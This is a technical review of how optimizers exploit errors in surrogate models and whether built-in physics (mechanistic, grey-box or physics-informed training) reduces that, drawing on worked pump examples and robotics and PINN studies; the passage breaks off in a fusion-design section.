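# Do physics-informed and grey-box surrogates resist exploitation by an optimizer?

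## How an optimizer exploits a surrogate, and what built-in physics can change

Engineers often search for the design that maximizes an objective, a number that measures how good a design is. Finding the true value often requires a laboratory experiment or a simulation that runs for hours. A surrogate is a fast model, fitted to data from a limited number of these evaluations, that replaces them during the search. An optimizer, which is any procedure that looks for the input with the best value, can then compare millions of designs on the surrogate. Finally, the engineer verifies the design the optimizer chose by running the original simulation or experiment on it.

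Designs optimized on a surrogate often perform worse than predicted when they are verified. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for inductors on millimetre-wave chips, where every candidate layout needs a slow electromagnetic simulation. Even when a surrogate is accurate on held-out data (examples kept out of the training), the optimizer can find a layout whose predicted deviation from the target is close to zero but whose deviation in the full simulation is large. The paper calls this the "optimization illusion" and reports that it occurs outside the range of the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. *Co4ICF* (2026), on shaping pulses for inertial confinement fusion, uses the more common name, model exploitation, and describes it as the optimizer finding inputs unlike the training data that score well on the surrogate but are physically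 invalid.

If a surrogate overrates designs because its predictions violate physical law, then a model that obeys the law should make fewer such errors.

### From black-box to mechanistic models

Models differ in how much physics they contain. A black-box model is a general regressor with no built-in physics, fitted only to data. Examples are polynomials, neural networks and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that interpolates between known points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction). A mechanistic or white-box model consists of physical equations, and the data determine only physical parameters such as a friction coefficient. Grey-box models, also called hybrid models, lie between the two. A grey-box model of a chemical reactor might keep the conservation of mass as an equation and learn the reaction rate from measurements.

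Physics can also be added to a general regressor without replacing any part of it. Physics-informed training adds a penalty to the training error when the model violates a law at the points where the training procedure checks it. A hard constraint is stricter because it builds the law into the model, so the model satisfies it for every input. This difference matters a good deal under optimization because an optimizer can pick inputs that were not checked during training.

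In their survey *Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022) rank differential equations as the strongest kind of physical knowledge, followed by symmetries (rotating an object leaves some of its properties unchanged) and then intuitive physics, such as the fact that objects persist when out of sight. They expect such knowledge to improve accuracy and robustness where data are sparse and noisy. This expectation is about prediction, and a model that predicts well on typical inputs may still predict poorly on inputs an optimizer selects.

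### The regret bound

Let f be the true objective and g the surrogate. Let x∗ be the true optimum, where f is highest, and x′ the design that the optimizer chooses, where g is highest. The regret is the value lost by trusting the surrogate, f(x∗) − f(x′). Adding and subtracting g at both designs splits it into three parts:

f(x∗) − f(x′) = [f(x∗) − g(x∗)] + [g(x∗) − g(x′)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x′ maximizes g. Dropping it leaves a bound:

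regret ≤ [f(x∗) − g(x∗)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the value of the true optimum. The second is the exploitation gap, the predicted value of the chosen design minus its verified value. If the surrogate is within ε of the true value everywhere, each bracket is at most ε and the regret is at most 2ε, but hardly any surrogate has this guarantee over a whole design space.

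Verification gives f(x′), which determines only one of the two brackets, the exploitation gap. The other depends on the surrogate's error at x∗, which nobody can check without knowing where x∗ is. A design that performs exactly as predicted may therefore still be poor.

Also, neither bracket means much on its own if the surrogate has a constant offset. Raising g by the same amount everywhere shrinks the first bracket and widens the second, but doesn't change which design is chosen. The choice depends on how the surrogate ranks the designs. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) make this exact by proving that a surrogate's choices are within ε of the best in every pool of candidates if and only if it never ranks two designs in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than ε.

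Built-in physics can enlarge or shrink either bracket. A correct law narrows the exploitation gap by removing errors that overstate performance, but a model that omits a real loss widens it. A law that is too pessimistic makes the model undervalue the true optimum, which enlarges the first bracket and steers the optimizer elsewhere.

### A pump with three measurements

A small invented example shows all of these. Let v be the speed of a pump, in arbitrary units. The benefit of pumping is proportional to speed and, by dimensional analysis, the power is proportional to speed cubed, so the true value is f(v) = 12v − v³. The best speed is v = 2, where the value is 16. The engineer has noise-free measurements at v = 0, 0.5 and 1, with values 0, 5.875 and 11.

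The quadratic 12.5v − 1.5v² passes through all three points. Its error is v(v − 0.5)(v − 1), which stays below 0.05 in size within the sampled range, from v = 0 to v = 1, but grows with the cube of the speed outside it. The optimizer selects v = 4.17, where the quadratic predicts 26.0 but verification gives −22.3.

The physical form av − bv³ also fits all three points, with a = 12 and b = 1. With the same data, the same optimizer now finds the optimum at v = 2, twice the highest measured speed, and verification confirms the predicted value of 16.

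Suppose next that the pump cavitates above v = 1.5, meaning that vapour bubbles form in the liquid and collapse, and that this reduces the value by 20(v − 1.5)². All three measurements lie below that speed, so neither fit changes to reflect the loss. The best possible value is now 14.9, at v = 1.61. With the physical form, the optimizer still chooses v = 2, where the predicted value is 16 but the pump delivers 11.

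| True objective | Surrogate | Chosen v | Predicted | Verified | Exploitation gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cavitation | Quadratic | 4.17 | 26.0 | −22.3 | 48.4 | 38.3 |
| No cavitation | av − bv³ | 2.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cavitation | av − bv⁴ | 1.51 | 13.4 | 14.7 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| Cavitation | Quadratic | 4.17 | 26.0 | −164.6 | 190.6 | 179.5 |
| Cavitation | av − bv³ | 2.00 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
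| Cavitation | Quadratic, v at most 1 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 3.9 |

The row with v⁴ is the pessimistic case. A surrogate built on a mistaken fourth-power law can still fit the three points exactly, but it predicts only 10 at v = 2, where the true value is 16, so the first bracket is 6. The optimizer stops short at v = 1.51. The verified result is better than predicted, and the engineer has no reason to suspect that a better speed exists.

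The last row matters most for judging physics-based surrogates. An engineer who keeps the plain quadratic but forbids speeds above the sampled range gets v = 1 and a value of 11, the same as with the incomplete physical model, without using any physics and with no disappointment. The regret bound does not apply to this row because x∗ lies outside the permitted range and the middle bracket, g(x∗) − g(x′), is no longer negative but 5.2. Restricting the search closes the exploitation gap, but it also prevents the optimizer from considering designs outside the permitted range.

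Incomplete physics still did far better than an unrestricted quadratic, with a regret of 3.9 against 179.5. So the verdict on the cubic form depends heavily on the alternative, and a fair test needs the cautious black-box model as well as the reckless one. (A measurement above v = 1.5 would expose the missing loss and allow a repair, which belongs with the correction of incomplete models.)

### Disappointment from selection alone

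The pump data contained no noise, and the whole gap came from extrapolation. A gap also appears when every option is well inside the data and no estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that when estimates are unbiased, the highest one is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it describes. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's error averages zero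 or more.

If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often, but it shrinks more slowly than the original article stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) report a simulation error in their *Correction to* that article. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At a spacing of two standard deviations, it is still 0.21, even though the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

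Searches on surrogates compare many more than ten options. Ma and Zhao prove that if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, screening N candidates inflates the winner's predicted value by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, where σ measures the size of the errors. They also construct cases with independent normal errors in which the inflation grows at the same rate. Going from a hundred candidates to a million raises the upper limit from 4.3σ to 7.4σ. Because the limit grows so slowly with N but in proportion to σ, making the errors smaller helps more than searching less.

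Physics has a plausible advantage here, apart from extrapolation. Noise in the data affects a model with two physical parameters less than a flexible regressor with thousands, so the physical model's σ should be smaller, provided that its form is right. Its errors are also more alike from one design to the next. Smith and Winkler show why that helps, using two equally good options whose values are each overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the chooser takes it. If the errors always coincide, both options are overestimated half the time and underestimated half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. A wrong physical constant produces errors that designs partly share, but seldom completely. An error that grows with speed, for example, still favours fast designs.

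Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which you combine each estimate with a prior expectation and choose by the combined value. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim questions where the probability distributions would come from, and for most black-box surrogates there is no good answer.

### Errors far from the data

Being more skeptical of the surrogate does not help much once the optimizer searches outside the data, because the surrogate's errors there need not average to zero. The quadratic pump model, for example, was too optimistic at every speed above 1.

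In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) study searches that rely on a fixed set of past evaluations. They derive a bound on the probability that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The bound depends partly on the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the training data. They then trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a standard test function of two variables with three equally good optima. Ranking errors became more frequent as the test included designs farther from the data, both for a surrogate trained on squared error and for two trained directly on ranking.

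The upper bound derived by Lyu and colleagues allows large errors far from the data but does not prove that they must occur, so it does not quite establish their conclusion that in some regimes no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. The cubic pump model, for example, ranked v = 2 correctly a full unit beyond its last measurement. Distance from the data is a good guide to the risk of error for a model that has only the data to go on. A model with a correct physical law can predict accurately farther away, but the data alone cannot show whether the law is correct there.

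A high score on an ordinary accuracy measure does not rule out exploitation. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can select the worst candidate of all even when its R², the share of variation in the true values that it accounts for, is arbitrarily close to 1. This happens because a search concentrates on rare errors. If a surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of designs, the probability that a search over N designs ends on one of them can grow roughly as N times p. An error that affects one design in ten thousand has a negligible effect on a random test but can determine the result of a search over ten thousand designs.

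They fitted 432 surrogates on tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate (settings for training machine-learning models, and neural-network architectures). The rank correlation between R² and the regret of the resulting search fell as low as 0.33. A test that imitates the search, by drawing a pool of candidates, letting the surrogate pick one and verifying that pick, had a correlation with search performance between 0.89 and 0.99. None of these tasks involves physical laws, but the argument applies to any kind of surrogate. Testing a physics-informed model on random new inputs, even ones that require extrapolation, is therefore a weaker test than imitating the search.

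### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

Accuracy on average may not be enough, but Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that a surrogate has to be accurate only at the designs the optimizer evaluates during its search.

Learning theory calls a class of functions PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a moderate number of random samples is enough, with high probability, to predict most values well. Convex functions are bowl-shaped and easy to minimize when one can evaluate them freely. Known impossibility results show that some classes of convex functions are PAC learnable, yet no algorithm can minimize them from such samples to any useful precision. One can learn almost everything about the function from the samples except the few features that determine where the minimum is.

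Qian and colleagues replace this with a condition tied to one optimizer. The surrogate must, with high probability, be within a fraction β of the true value at every design this optimizer visits when it runs on the surrogate. They prove that the condition suffices in several settings. One is greedy search on objectives with diminishing returns, where the search builds a set by repeatedly adding the item with the largest predicted gain. With exact values and ten items, the search reaches at least 65% of the best possible value. Their formula lowers this guarantee to 59% for β = 0.01 and to 30% for β = 0.1. The surrogate therefore has to be very accurate even along the optimizer's path, because the guarantee allows for an error at each of the ten steps.

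An optimizer that follows slopes needs accurate slopes. For gradient descent on a convex function, Qian and colleagues bound the final error by two terms. The first shrinks as the number of steps grows. The second is the error in the surrogate's gradient times the width of the search region, and more steps do not reduce it. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about engineering surrogates. If the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the gradient error controls how far the computed solution lies from the true one. In the pump example, the quadratic has a slope of 9.5 at v = 1, where the true slope is 9, and this error is harmless. At v = 2 its slope is 6.5 where the true slope is zero, so the optimizer continues past the best speed.

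The optimizer's path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows where the surrogate must be accurate until the optimizer has run on it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the real path is unavailable in practice. Their method builds artificial paths from the existing data, and they say that the theorems motivate this method but do not formally imply it.

Some algorithms avoid the circularity by checking the model as they go. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes the standard scheme, in which the model needs to be accurate only in a small region around the current point and an acceptance test guards against trusting it too much. In the pump example, a step limit of 0.5 would lead from v = 1 to a measurement at v = 1.5, where the quadratic is wrong by 0.75 instead of 48. However, the scheme needs a steady supply of expensive evaluations,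 which the surrogate was meant to save.

Physics is attractive because it might make the surrogate accurate along the path without those evaluations. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for designs with a generative model and a fixed surrogate. To limit exploitation, the method uses physics penalties, checks feasibility and stays close to known designs. The paper presents these as practical safeguards and claims no general guarantee, since the search can still reach designs where the surrogate is inaccurate. The cavitating pump illustrates this risk, because the cubic law held at every measured speed and failed only between v = 1.5 and v = 2, in the last quarter of the path to the chosen design.

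## Mechanistic models with fitted parameters

The cubic pump model had two unknown numbers to fit. A mechanistic model of a robot uses equations of motion that follow from Newton's laws, and these contain many more unknowns, such as masses, lengths and friction coefficients. Engineers call fitting these unknowns parameter identification.

### Fitting masses and lengths

Let x be the positions of the robot's parts, ẋ their velocities, u the motor commands and θ the physical parameters. The equations of motion give the acceleration as f(x, ẋ, u; θ). To fit the model, the engineer records the motion at many moments and looks for the θ that minimizes the squared difference between measured and predicted accelerations:

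Σᵢ ‖ẍᵢ − f(xᵢ, ẋᵢ, uᵢ; θ)‖²

Gradient descent starts from a guess, then repeatedly computes how the error changes with each parameter and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Neural networks learn the same way, but their parameters are thousands of weights with no physical meaning.

The best fit can turn out to be physically impossible, for example a link with negative mass. Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Physics Models for Real-world Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out with a change of variables. Instead of the mass m, gradient descent adjusts an unrestricted number s, and the model uses m = s², which cannot be negative. Moments of inertia, which measure a body's resistance to rotation about each of three perpendicular axes, need more care because none of them can exceed the sum of the other two.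 The model therefore computes them from three unrestricted numbers a, b and c:

J₁ = b² + c², J₂ = a² + c², J₃ = a² + b²

The sum J₂ + J₃ − J₁ equals 2a², which is never negative, and the same holds for the other two combinations, so gradient descent can vary a, b and c freely without breaking the rule.

A fitted length or mass is a global parameter, meaning that it has the same value in every state. For example, the angular acceleration of a pendulum on a rigid rod is proportional to the sine of its angle and inversely proportional to its length. Recordings of swings up to 20° determine the length, and that length is equally valid when the pendulum is nearly upright. A straight line fitted to the same data, with acceleration proportional to the angle, is off by only about 2% at 20°, but at 170° it predicts an acceleration 17 times too large. A neural network would make some other error there,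 which could not be predicted from the recordings.

The equation has to hold in the new region. For example, if the pendulum hangs on a string instead of a rod, the equation fails as soon as the string goes slack.

### The ball-in-a-cup experiment

Lutter and colleagues tested mechanistic and black-box models on a task that depends on such a string. A robot arm holds a cup with a ball hanging from it by the string, and has to swing the ball up and catch it in the cup.

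Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule or plan for the robot's movements, by trying out policies and favouring those that earn a high reward. Model-based reinforcement learning tries them out inside a learned model. The model is the surrogate, the policy is the design, and verification means running the policy on the robot. Lutter and colleagues used the offline version, which collects no new measurements after the model is fitted, because it is the most vulnerable to model exploitation.

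Their model treats the ball as a particle whose distance from the cup cannot exceed the string length r. Let Δ be the position of the ball relative to the cup. While the string is slack, only gravity acts on the ball. While it is taut, ‖Δ‖² stays constant, so its second time derivative is zero, which gives Δ·Δ̈ + ‖Δ̇‖² = 0. Substituting the accelerations of the ball and the cup and solving for the force of the string gives

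F = −mσ · [Δ·γ − Δ·ẍ_c + ‖Δ̇‖²] / (‖Δ‖² + δ) · Δ

Here m is the mass of the ball, γ the acceleration due to gravity, ẍ_c the acceleration of the cup, and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor σ is a smooth switch that is near 0 when the string is slack and near 1 when it is taut. For a ball hanging at rest, the formula gives an upward force equal to the ball's weight. The simulation also pulls the ball back if numerical errors carry it farther than the string allows. Because the switch is smooth, the whole formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can fit the string length along with the other parameters.

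The training data came from two movements. The arm first made fast, wave-like motions for 40 seconds, which the researchers used to identify the arm's parameters. It then moved slowly for 40 seconds so that the ball swung without touching anything, and they averaged five recordings of this movement to reduce noise. The data total four minutes and include no swing-up, so the model had to extrapolate.

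The policy search drew arm movements from a probability distribution, simulated each one in the model, and shifted the distribution towards the high-reward movements, limiting the size of each shift. The reward was high when the ball came close to the opening of the cup, and it penalized extreme joint positions and speeds.

For comparison, Lutter and colleagues trained two neural networks, a feedforward network and an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The networks only had to learn the string's behaviour, by predicting the ball's acceleration from the motion of the arm and the ball. They also had an advantage over the mechanistic model, because their training data included all the data from that model's evaluation, some of it from successful catches, and their policy search used what the paper calls the true reward. The ball's motion still came from the network, so presumably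 only the cup's position and orientation were "true".

A third competing model used the mechanistic equations with parameters measured by hand. The researchers tested the policies on the real arm and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that represents the string differently, as a chain of small rigid bodies. The table gives the share of policies from the ten best seeds that transferred, meaning they caught the ball when tested. Each seed is one run of the policy search from its own random starting point.

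| Model | Simulation, 40 cm string | Robot, 40 cm | Robot, 35 cm | Robot, 45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LSTM | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Mechanistic, hand-measured parameters | 64% | 0% | – | – |
| Mechanistic, fitted parameters | 52% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The networks failed because the search exploited their errors. They predicted that the ball would drift almost immediately from below the cup to positions that the string would not allow. At those positions the predicted motion was essentially random, and the search found arm movements for which the predicted ball jumped into the cup. Different seeds led to very different movements, so each network must have contained many such exploitable errors. When a policy from the fitted mechanistic model failed, the ball usually came close and bounced off the cup or the arm.

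Policies from the model with hand-measured parameters did slightly better in simulation than those from the fitted model, but on the robot the ball always overshot and hit the arm. The right equations were therefore not enough without fitted parameters. Fitting may have helped because it partly made up for effects that the equations leave out, such as friction in the arm's cable drives, though the experiment did not test this.

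The percentages cover only the best ten of the 50 seeds the researchers ran per model on the robot, so 60% means six policies. If they ranked the seeds by performance on the robot, the success rate over all 50 was probably nearer 12%, and nearer 6% for the 35 cm string. Someone who trains and relies on a single policy should expect a rate closer to these lower figures. (For the simulation, the paper gives 150 seeds in one place and 50 in another.) Selecting the best ten does not explain the networks' zero, since selection could only have raised it. The best policy for each string length was reliable, succeeding in 70% to 100% of repeated attempts.

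### Could more data or caution have rescued the networks?

Lutter and colleagues argue that more data could not have repaired the networks. A ball on a string is usually exactly the string's length from the cup, sometimes closer, and never farther. To swing the ball up, the search has to plan with the string taut, so a small prediction error puts the ball farther from the cup than the string allows. No experiment can produce a measurement there, so no amount of data can determine what the network predicts for those positions.

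This argument is consistent with the result that adding recordings of successful catches to the training data did not produce a single success. However, the search does not require accurate predictions at impossible states as long as it avoids them. One could reject every trajectory in which the ball is too far from the cup, but that would be adding the string constraint back by hand. A penalty on uncertainty requires no physics, and the networks in this experiment did not have one.

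Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested this safeguard on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Offline Robotic World Model*. Their black-box model has five output heads that each predict the robot's next state. The heads tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The policy search maximizes the reward minus λ times this disagreement. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but on the true dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk. It walked with λ at 1 and mostly stood still with λ at 2 or above. The team also trained a policy only on recordings from the physical robot, and a video shows the physical robot walking with that policy.

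Offline optimization can therefore work with a black-box model, so the networks' 0% in the ball-in-a-cup task seems partly due to an unprotected search. However, the protected model's training settings list six million recorded steps, or about 33 hours of motion at 50 steps a second, compared with four minutes for the ball and cup (though the tasks differ). The right λ also lay in a fairly narrow range, and Li, Krause and Hutter acknowledge that it may need tuning for each task. Tuning requires verification, which an offline method is supposed to avoid.

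Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found the method hard to reproduce. Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on the original team's small released data set of about 8,000 steps. Policies trained in three of these rebuilt models fell in every test episode, although the models had predicted returns of 3.8 to 5.1 for them. A policy trained in the team's own released model had a lower predicted return, 2.1, but fell in only 10% of episodes. The released recordings contain no falls, and the rebuilt models almost never predicted one. Adding the five heads and the penalty produced one policy that stood still and another that always fell.

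Unlike overstretched strings, falls can be recorded by a robot, so more data might help here. Singh generated six million steps of more varied motion, and the policies still did not walk, but this result is hard to interpret because of two design mistakes that Singh reports, including training on only about a tenth of the data. Verification also took place in a physics simulator that Singh had built and fitted to the recordings, rather than on hardware. The audit shows that an uncertainty penalty is fragile when data are scarce. The audit included no policies trained in a mechanistic model, so it cannot show that such a model would have done better.

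### Later comparisons in reinforcement learning

Several later studies fix the form of the equations but learn more than a few numbers. In Lagrangian mechanics, a system's motion follows from its kinetic and potential energy. A Lagrangian neural network learns these energies as functions of the system's state, and the equations of motion convert them into accelerations.

Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same learning algorithm with a Lagrangian network and with a plain one on seven simulated systems. Both versions solved four, but only the Lagrangian version solved the other three, which were pendulum-like chains of two or three links. On the Acrobot, a two-link chain, the Lagrangian version reached an average return of 912 after half a million steps, while the plain version reached 765 after two million.

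Better accuracy did not always lead to better policies. On a simple pendulum, the Lagrangian model's prediction error was about 30 times smaller than the plain network's, but both returns were about 787. Ramesh and Ravindran attribute the varying benefit of accuracy to how fast small errors grow. They measured how fast two nearly identical starting states drift apart under the trained policies. The states converged in the three easiest systems, so the plain network's errors did little harm there, but they separated quickly in all three systems where the plain network failed.

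These results are less informative about exploitation than the ball-in-a-cup experiment. After each round of training, the policy ran in the true environment and the model learned from the new data, so it could correct any errors the policy had exploited. The simulated systems also had no friction or contacts, so the Lagrangian equations were exactly right. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that an agent trained in a physics-informed model did far better than the same agent trained in a fully data-driven model, which predicted poorly in unfamiliar states.

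In *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested their method on balancing a simulated pendulum. It reached the target return after about 30,000 steps or slightly fewer, compared with 36,500 for a network with physical constraints and nearly 90,000 for learning without a model. The experiment measured learning speed and did not include a plain black-box model, so it doesn't show whether building physics into a model prevents an optimizer from exploiting it.

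*PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the ball-in-a-cup experiment. Its robot pushes an object into a target position or flips it over by poking it. The model consists of the equations for rigid bodies in three dimensions, and gradient descent fits mass, inertia, friction and bounciness to camera images. In the simulated tests, it learned from one recording of a straight push, while Dreamer V2, a well-known black-box model, had 100 recordings. No method could collect more data during the policy search.

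| Model used for training the policy | Push, simulated | Flip, simulated | Push, robot | Flip, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V2 (black-box) | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| Physics simulator, random parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D physics, fitted | 55% | 8% | 35% | 5% |
| 3D physics, fitted without gradients | 58% | 11% | 40% | 10% |
| PIN-WM | 92% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| PIN-WM, parameters varied by up to 10% | 97% | 83% | 75% | 65% |

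The second row shows the same problem as the hand-measured parameters, since a physics simulator with the wrong numbers produced no successes. The two-dimensional model shows the effect of missing physics. It is adequate for pushing an object across a table but cannot represent the object turning over.

Dreamer's failure is harder to interpret. In the flipping task, its predictions of the object's position were off by an average of 23 cm after a single action, compared with 1.4 cm for PIN-WM. Errors that large would mislead a policy even if the search didn't exploit them. The pushing task hints more strongly that the kind of error matters. There the two-dimensional model had about the same rotation error as Dreamer (0.54 radians against 0.56) and about half the position error, yet its policies succeeded 55% of the time against 1% for Dreamer's. Physically consistent errors may be harder to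 exploit, but the two models also produced their camera images differently, which could explain part of the gap.

The simulated tests favour PIN-WM because the target was also a simulator, so the parameters had true values to recover. The equations were only approximately right for the real robot, and success fell from 97% in simulation to 75% on the robot for pushing, and from 83% to 65% for flipping. Varying the fitted parameters by up to 10% during the policy search helped on both tasks, in simulation and on the robot. A policy that has to work for a range of masses and frictions cannot depend on one slightly wrong value, but this variation cannot add a force that the equations leave out.

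## Physical laws as penalties during training

Physics-informed training can use whatever physical laws are known, even if they determine only part of a system's behaviour, whereas a mechanistic model needs equations that determine all of it.

### The loss function

Suppose that a network u_θ with weights θ predicts a quantity such as a displacement at an input x. If the law is a differential equation, one can move all its terms to one side, so that they add up to zero wherever the law holds. Inserting the network's prediction then gives the residual R(x; θ), which measures how badly the prediction violates the law at x. Training minimizes

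L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (u_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ R(zⱼ; θ)²

The first term is the usual error on N measurements uᵢ. The second penalizes violations of the law at M inputs zⱼ, called collocation points, and the weight λ sets how much these violations count relative to errors on the data. Many applications add a similar term for boundary and initial conditions. The software computes the derivatives that appear in R from the network itself, so a collocation point requires no measurement.

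Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, demonstrates the benefit on a damped oscillator, a vibrating mass whose swings die out. The data were ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds. A plain network fitted the measurements but went wrong between them. With 30 collocation points spread over the first second, the network followed the exact solution for that whole second. When Kumar evaluated the same network up to 2 seconds, its predictions drifted after the first second, and by the end they no longer oscillated. The oscillator still obeyed the law after 1 second, but there were no collocation points there to penalize the network for violating it.

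### What a small loss leaves open

The pump example shows why this can happen. Every function of the form av − bv³ satisfies the law v²g″ − 3vg′ + 3g = 0. Suppose that an engineer trains a flexible surrogate with this law as a penalty, using the three measured speeds (0, 0.5 and 1) as collocation points, and that training arrives at

g(v) = 12v − v³ + c·[v(v − 0.5)(v − 1)]³

The added term and its first two derivatives are zero at all three speeds. The surrogate therefore matches every measurement and satisfies the law at every collocation point, so its loss is zero for any c. With c = 1, its error is at most about 0.0001 between v = 0 and v = 1. At v = 2 it predicts 43, but the true value is 16. The prediction keeps rising with speed, so an optimizer would choose the highest speed allowed.

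More collocation points within the sampled range would not rule this out, since one can construct a similar function for any finite number of them. A single point at v = 2 would expose the error, because the residual there is about 3,000.

This function is contrived, but real training can also produce a network that satisfies the law only at the points where it is checked. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) trained networks on the convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at constant speed. When the speed was high, the network predicted zero over most of the domain despite a low training loss. In the regions where it failed, the residual dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. Training failed similarly on the wave equation with a grid of 144 points, although earlier work had succeeded with 10,201. When Andersen and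 Matsubara also penalized the slope of the residual, which forces the residual to stay small around each point, training succeeded with the same 144 points.

Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, prove that the training loss can approach zero while the true risk, which averages the error over the whole domain, grows without limit. They also prove that a penalty on the size of the weights prevents this, even if the penalty shrinks slowly as the number of collocation points grows. The penalty gives no guarantee outside the region the collocation points are drawn from.

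Optimizers tend to leave the region that the training data covers well. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026) describes gradient-based searches that reached layouts unlike most of the training data, where the neural surrogate systematically overestimated performance. In preliminary runs, the surrogate and the fluid simulation differed by 0.11, enough to make the chosen layout useless.

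Collocation points need no simulations, so they can be placed anywhere the optimizer may search. This is an advantage over plain regression, but covering the space becomes difficult as the number of design variables grows. Twelve points per axis make 144 points in two dimensions and about 62 billion in ten. The design variables also have to be inputs to the network. Kumar points out that a standard physics-informed network represents the solution to one problem and has to be retrained for a new load or material.

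Physics-informed operator networks avoid the retraining by taking the problem's conditions as inputs. *Accelerated Gradient-based Design Optimization Via Differentiable Physics-Informed Neural Operator* (2025) used one to optimize the curing of aerospace composites, and found good settings three times as fast as with gradient-free methods. That speedup is not evidence that the chosen settings perform as predicted. A review of the field, *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), concludes that even with the physics loss, a network's predictions are physically valid only in scenarios it was trained on.

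### How far these networks extrapolate

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network for each of four equations on the first half of a time interval and tested it on the second half. All four networks were accurate in the first half. In the second half, the networks for the two diffusion equations stayed close to the true solution, but the networks for the Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow) and the Allen–Cahn equation (which describes how two phases separate) did not. On the Burgers equation, the average relative error rose from 0.3% to 53%, and the average size of the residual from 0.008 to 1.2.

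Even where predictions remained good, the error grew exponentially with time. Once a network fitted the first half well, larger networks, more points from that half and longer training made no difference to accuracy outside it, at least for these equations.

Fesser and colleagues trace the difference to the mix of wavelengths that make up each solution. The networks extrapolated well when the waves only lost height, but failed when the mix shifted over time. This helps explain the failures, but using it to predict whether a new network will extrapolate well requires some knowledge of the solution in the new region, which the surrogate was supposed to provide.

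Training first on related equations cut the extrapolation error for the Burgers equation by 82% when the earlier training included the second half of the interval, and by 51% when it did not. Accuracy in the first half got worse in both cases. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) reports an average reduction in extrapolation error of 40% on three equations. That method retrains the network with adjustable activation functions and a few extra collocation points where the residual is largest, so part of the gain may come from imposing the law in places where it was not imposed before.

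*Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) lists more encouraging results, including studies in which such networks were accurate just outside their training region and one that successfully predicted fatigue cracks in gas turbine nozzles from limited data. *VERaiPHY* (2026) says that these networks can in principle extrapolate, but that users should always validate the result and attach an uncertainty estimate. A low average error over the new region would not be enough for optimization, because a search concentrates on rare errors.

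### One-sided limits for approximate laws

*Co4ICF* trained a surrogate with a physics penalty and then ran an optimizer on it. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers heat the surface of a small fuel capsule. The outer layer boils off, or ablates, and pushes the rest of the capsule inward, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The design is the laser pulse, given as its power at 160 moments. From the pulse and three properties of the capsule, the surrogate predicts the fuel's density, velocity and temperature over time, along with the position of the boundary between the remaining fuel and the ablated material.

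A standard formula gives the rate at which mass ablates for a given laser intensity. The paper uses it to set three limits at every time step:

- The remaining mass m cannot exceed M_lim, the initial mass minus the mass ablated so far.
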